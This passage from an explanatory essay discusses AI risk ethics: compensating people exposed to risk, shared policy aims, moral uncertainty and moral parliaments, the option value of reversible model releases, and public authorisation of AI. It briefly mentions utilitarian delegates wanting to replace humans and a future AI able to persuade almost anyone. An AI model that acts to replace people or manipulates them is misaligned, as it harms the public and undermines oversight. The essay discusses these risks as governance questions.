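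Setting the amount of compensation is a problem. At the American value of a statistical life, a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth 1,300 dollars. If the figure in the girl's country were a tenth as high, she would receive 130 dollars for the same risk, so it would cost the least to endanger poor people. Paying everyone on Earth the American amount would cost more than 10 trillion dollars. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for all the risks they create, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful experiments.

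### Aims that many parties share

In the same paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people with different values can work together by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change each party's policies, whatever those policies are now. Suppose one party gives economic equality a weight of 1 and another gives it a weight of 3. If AI seems likely to concentrate wealth, both may have reason to raise that weight by 1. They will still disagree, at 2 and 4, but they can support the same change.

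This method produces twelve aims.

| Area | Aims |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fast progress, AI safety, the means to prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination, limited disruption |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone, a little generosity towards many causes, reasonable continuity in wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds, foresight about creating new beings |
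| Process | Wise and technically informed decisions, the ability to act quickly, adaptable rules |

Aiming for at least a little generosity from the owners of AI could make disagreements over distributional weights less important. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of output could give everyone 40,000 dollars a year. Whether the owners gave away 1 percent or 10 percent would then matter less than whether they gave anything at all. But this depends on enormous growth, and on the people who control the wealth caring at least slightly about everyone else.

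The aims can also conflict. Faster progress may leave less time for safety research, and preventing a failure of coordination might require intensive global surveillance, which could concentrate power. If one plan does better on some aims and worse on others, the list can't be used to rank the plans. It is most useful for finding omissions, such as a plan that covers safety and growth but not digital minds.

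### Uncertainty between moral theories

A person who doesn't know which moral theory is right could give weight to several. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) discusses a rule for doing this called maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each option, the person multiplies how good it is according to each theory by the probability that the theory is correct, then adds the results. This is much like calculating expected value, with theories in place of outcomes.

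| What the theory cares about | Probability that it is correct | Value of launching instead of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Rights of the people put at risk | 60% | −20 |
| Welfare of people alive now | 39% | +10 |
| Welfare of everyone who might ever live | 1% | +1,000,000 |

The first two theories contribute −12 and +3.9, which together favour waiting. The third contributes +10,000, so under this rule the government should launch because of a theory it thinks is almost certainly wrong. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) discusses this problem. The rule also requires a common unit for rights and welfare, which may be even harder to find than one for Ann's welfare and Bob's.

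A moral parliament avoids the first problem. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) explains that each theory receives delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates negotiate and vote. In a parliament of 100, the third theory would have one delegate, however high the stakes are under that theory, and the launch would lose 60 votes to 40.

With simple majority voting, the 60 delegates could ignore the other 40 on every question. Bostrom suggested in 2009 that delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, even though the option with the most votes wins. The majority would then have a reason to bargain, and might, for example, accept a limited launch in hospitals in return for strict rules on consent.

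But someone has to assign the probabilities, and there is no agreed way to test a moral theory. Voting can also produce Condorcet's cycles again. If three equal delegations ranked three policies as the three countries ranked their tax plans, a majority would prefer another policy to whichever one the parliament chose. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* adds that a parliament would not guarantee a good result for people, since its utilitarian delegates might want to replace us.

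### The value of being able to stop

Moral uncertainty is also a reason to keep decisions reversible. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that we should be able to change the goals we give AI systems as we discover our moral mistakes. The same reasoning applies to factual mistakes. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Utah's pilot relies on the same idea, but how much delay is worthwhile depends on how good the tests are. If tests never condemn a good system, waiting for them is better than an irreversible release when

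$$c < r\,(1-q)\,L$$

where *c* is the cost of waiting, *q* is the chance that the system is good, *L* is the harm if it is bad, and *r* is the chance that tests would expose a bad one. Suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of bringing 100 units of benefit and a 20 percent chance of doing 200 units of harm. Perfect tests would justify a delay costing up to 40 units, but tests that exposed only a fifth of bad systems would justify a cost of no more than 8.

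Waiting has irreversible costs too, since patients die in the meantime and a rival may release something worse.

Some releases are easier to undo than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. A hospital that has replaced its radiologists may struggle to return to its old methods, even if the software company would take the product back. Option value, the value of keeping later choices open, is therefore a reason to release a model through the company's servers before letting people download it, and to train staff to work without it.

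Governments can sometimes reduce the harm from waiting by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. A government might speed up work on vaccines and slow down work on models that could help someone design a virus. This is harder when the same research contributes to both.

### Who may decide?

Somebody still has to choose the reasonable weights, set the limit on risk and assign probabilities to moral theories. Anthropic polled Americans about their hopes for AI in late 2025 and also asked whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used.

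| Institution | Share who trust it to decide |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The survey also found that 71 percent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, with support at 79 percent among Democrats and 68 percent among Republicans. But a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two of eight policy areas, privacy and child safety. When people chose the best ways to make AI serve humanity, 47 percent picked legal liability for companies, 44 percent picked putting safety before growth, and 27 percent picked slowing development for safety.

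These results are evidence against leaving the decision to companies, but they don't show that Americans would be happy to leave it to the government. They also measure trust, which differs from authority. Someone may distrust Congress and still think it has the right to set taxes. And a survey of Americans can't show what people elsewhere would accept.

One argument for public authorisation is that the public bears the risk. The Health and Safety Executive wrote that judgments about tolerable risk "are not matters for experts alone", but also for the people who have to bear the risk. Koessler and colleagues similarly regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set limits on AI risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have not established a socially accepted trade-off between risk and benefit, and that promoters of AI have instead used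 arguments about an arms race, which lower safety standards.

British nuclear regulation shows how public authorisation can work, though the process was slow. In 1986 the head of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The regulator did so in 1988 and invited comments, the inquiry into Hinkley Point then examined them, and the revised version appeared in 1992. AI companies release several generations of models in six years, but the public could authorise general limits in advance and leave regulators to apply them, rather than approve every model.

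Voters can also choose badly, or impose a risk on a minority for the majority's benefit. Authorisation gives a decision legitimacy without making it a net benefit, so it would work best with some protection for people the decision harms. Bostrom and colleagues add that a future AI might be able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Consent would then mean little unless people had capable AI advisers of their own. These problems are good reasons to design public authorisation carefully. They do little to justify letting companies decide alone, because companies can also choose badly and might control the persuasive AI.

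Even a fair national vote would leave out most of the people exposed to a global risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for coordination among "all relevant companies and governments" to halt the race. If "relevant" means only those able to build superintelligence, the girl in Azerbaijan would bear the risk with no one to represent her.
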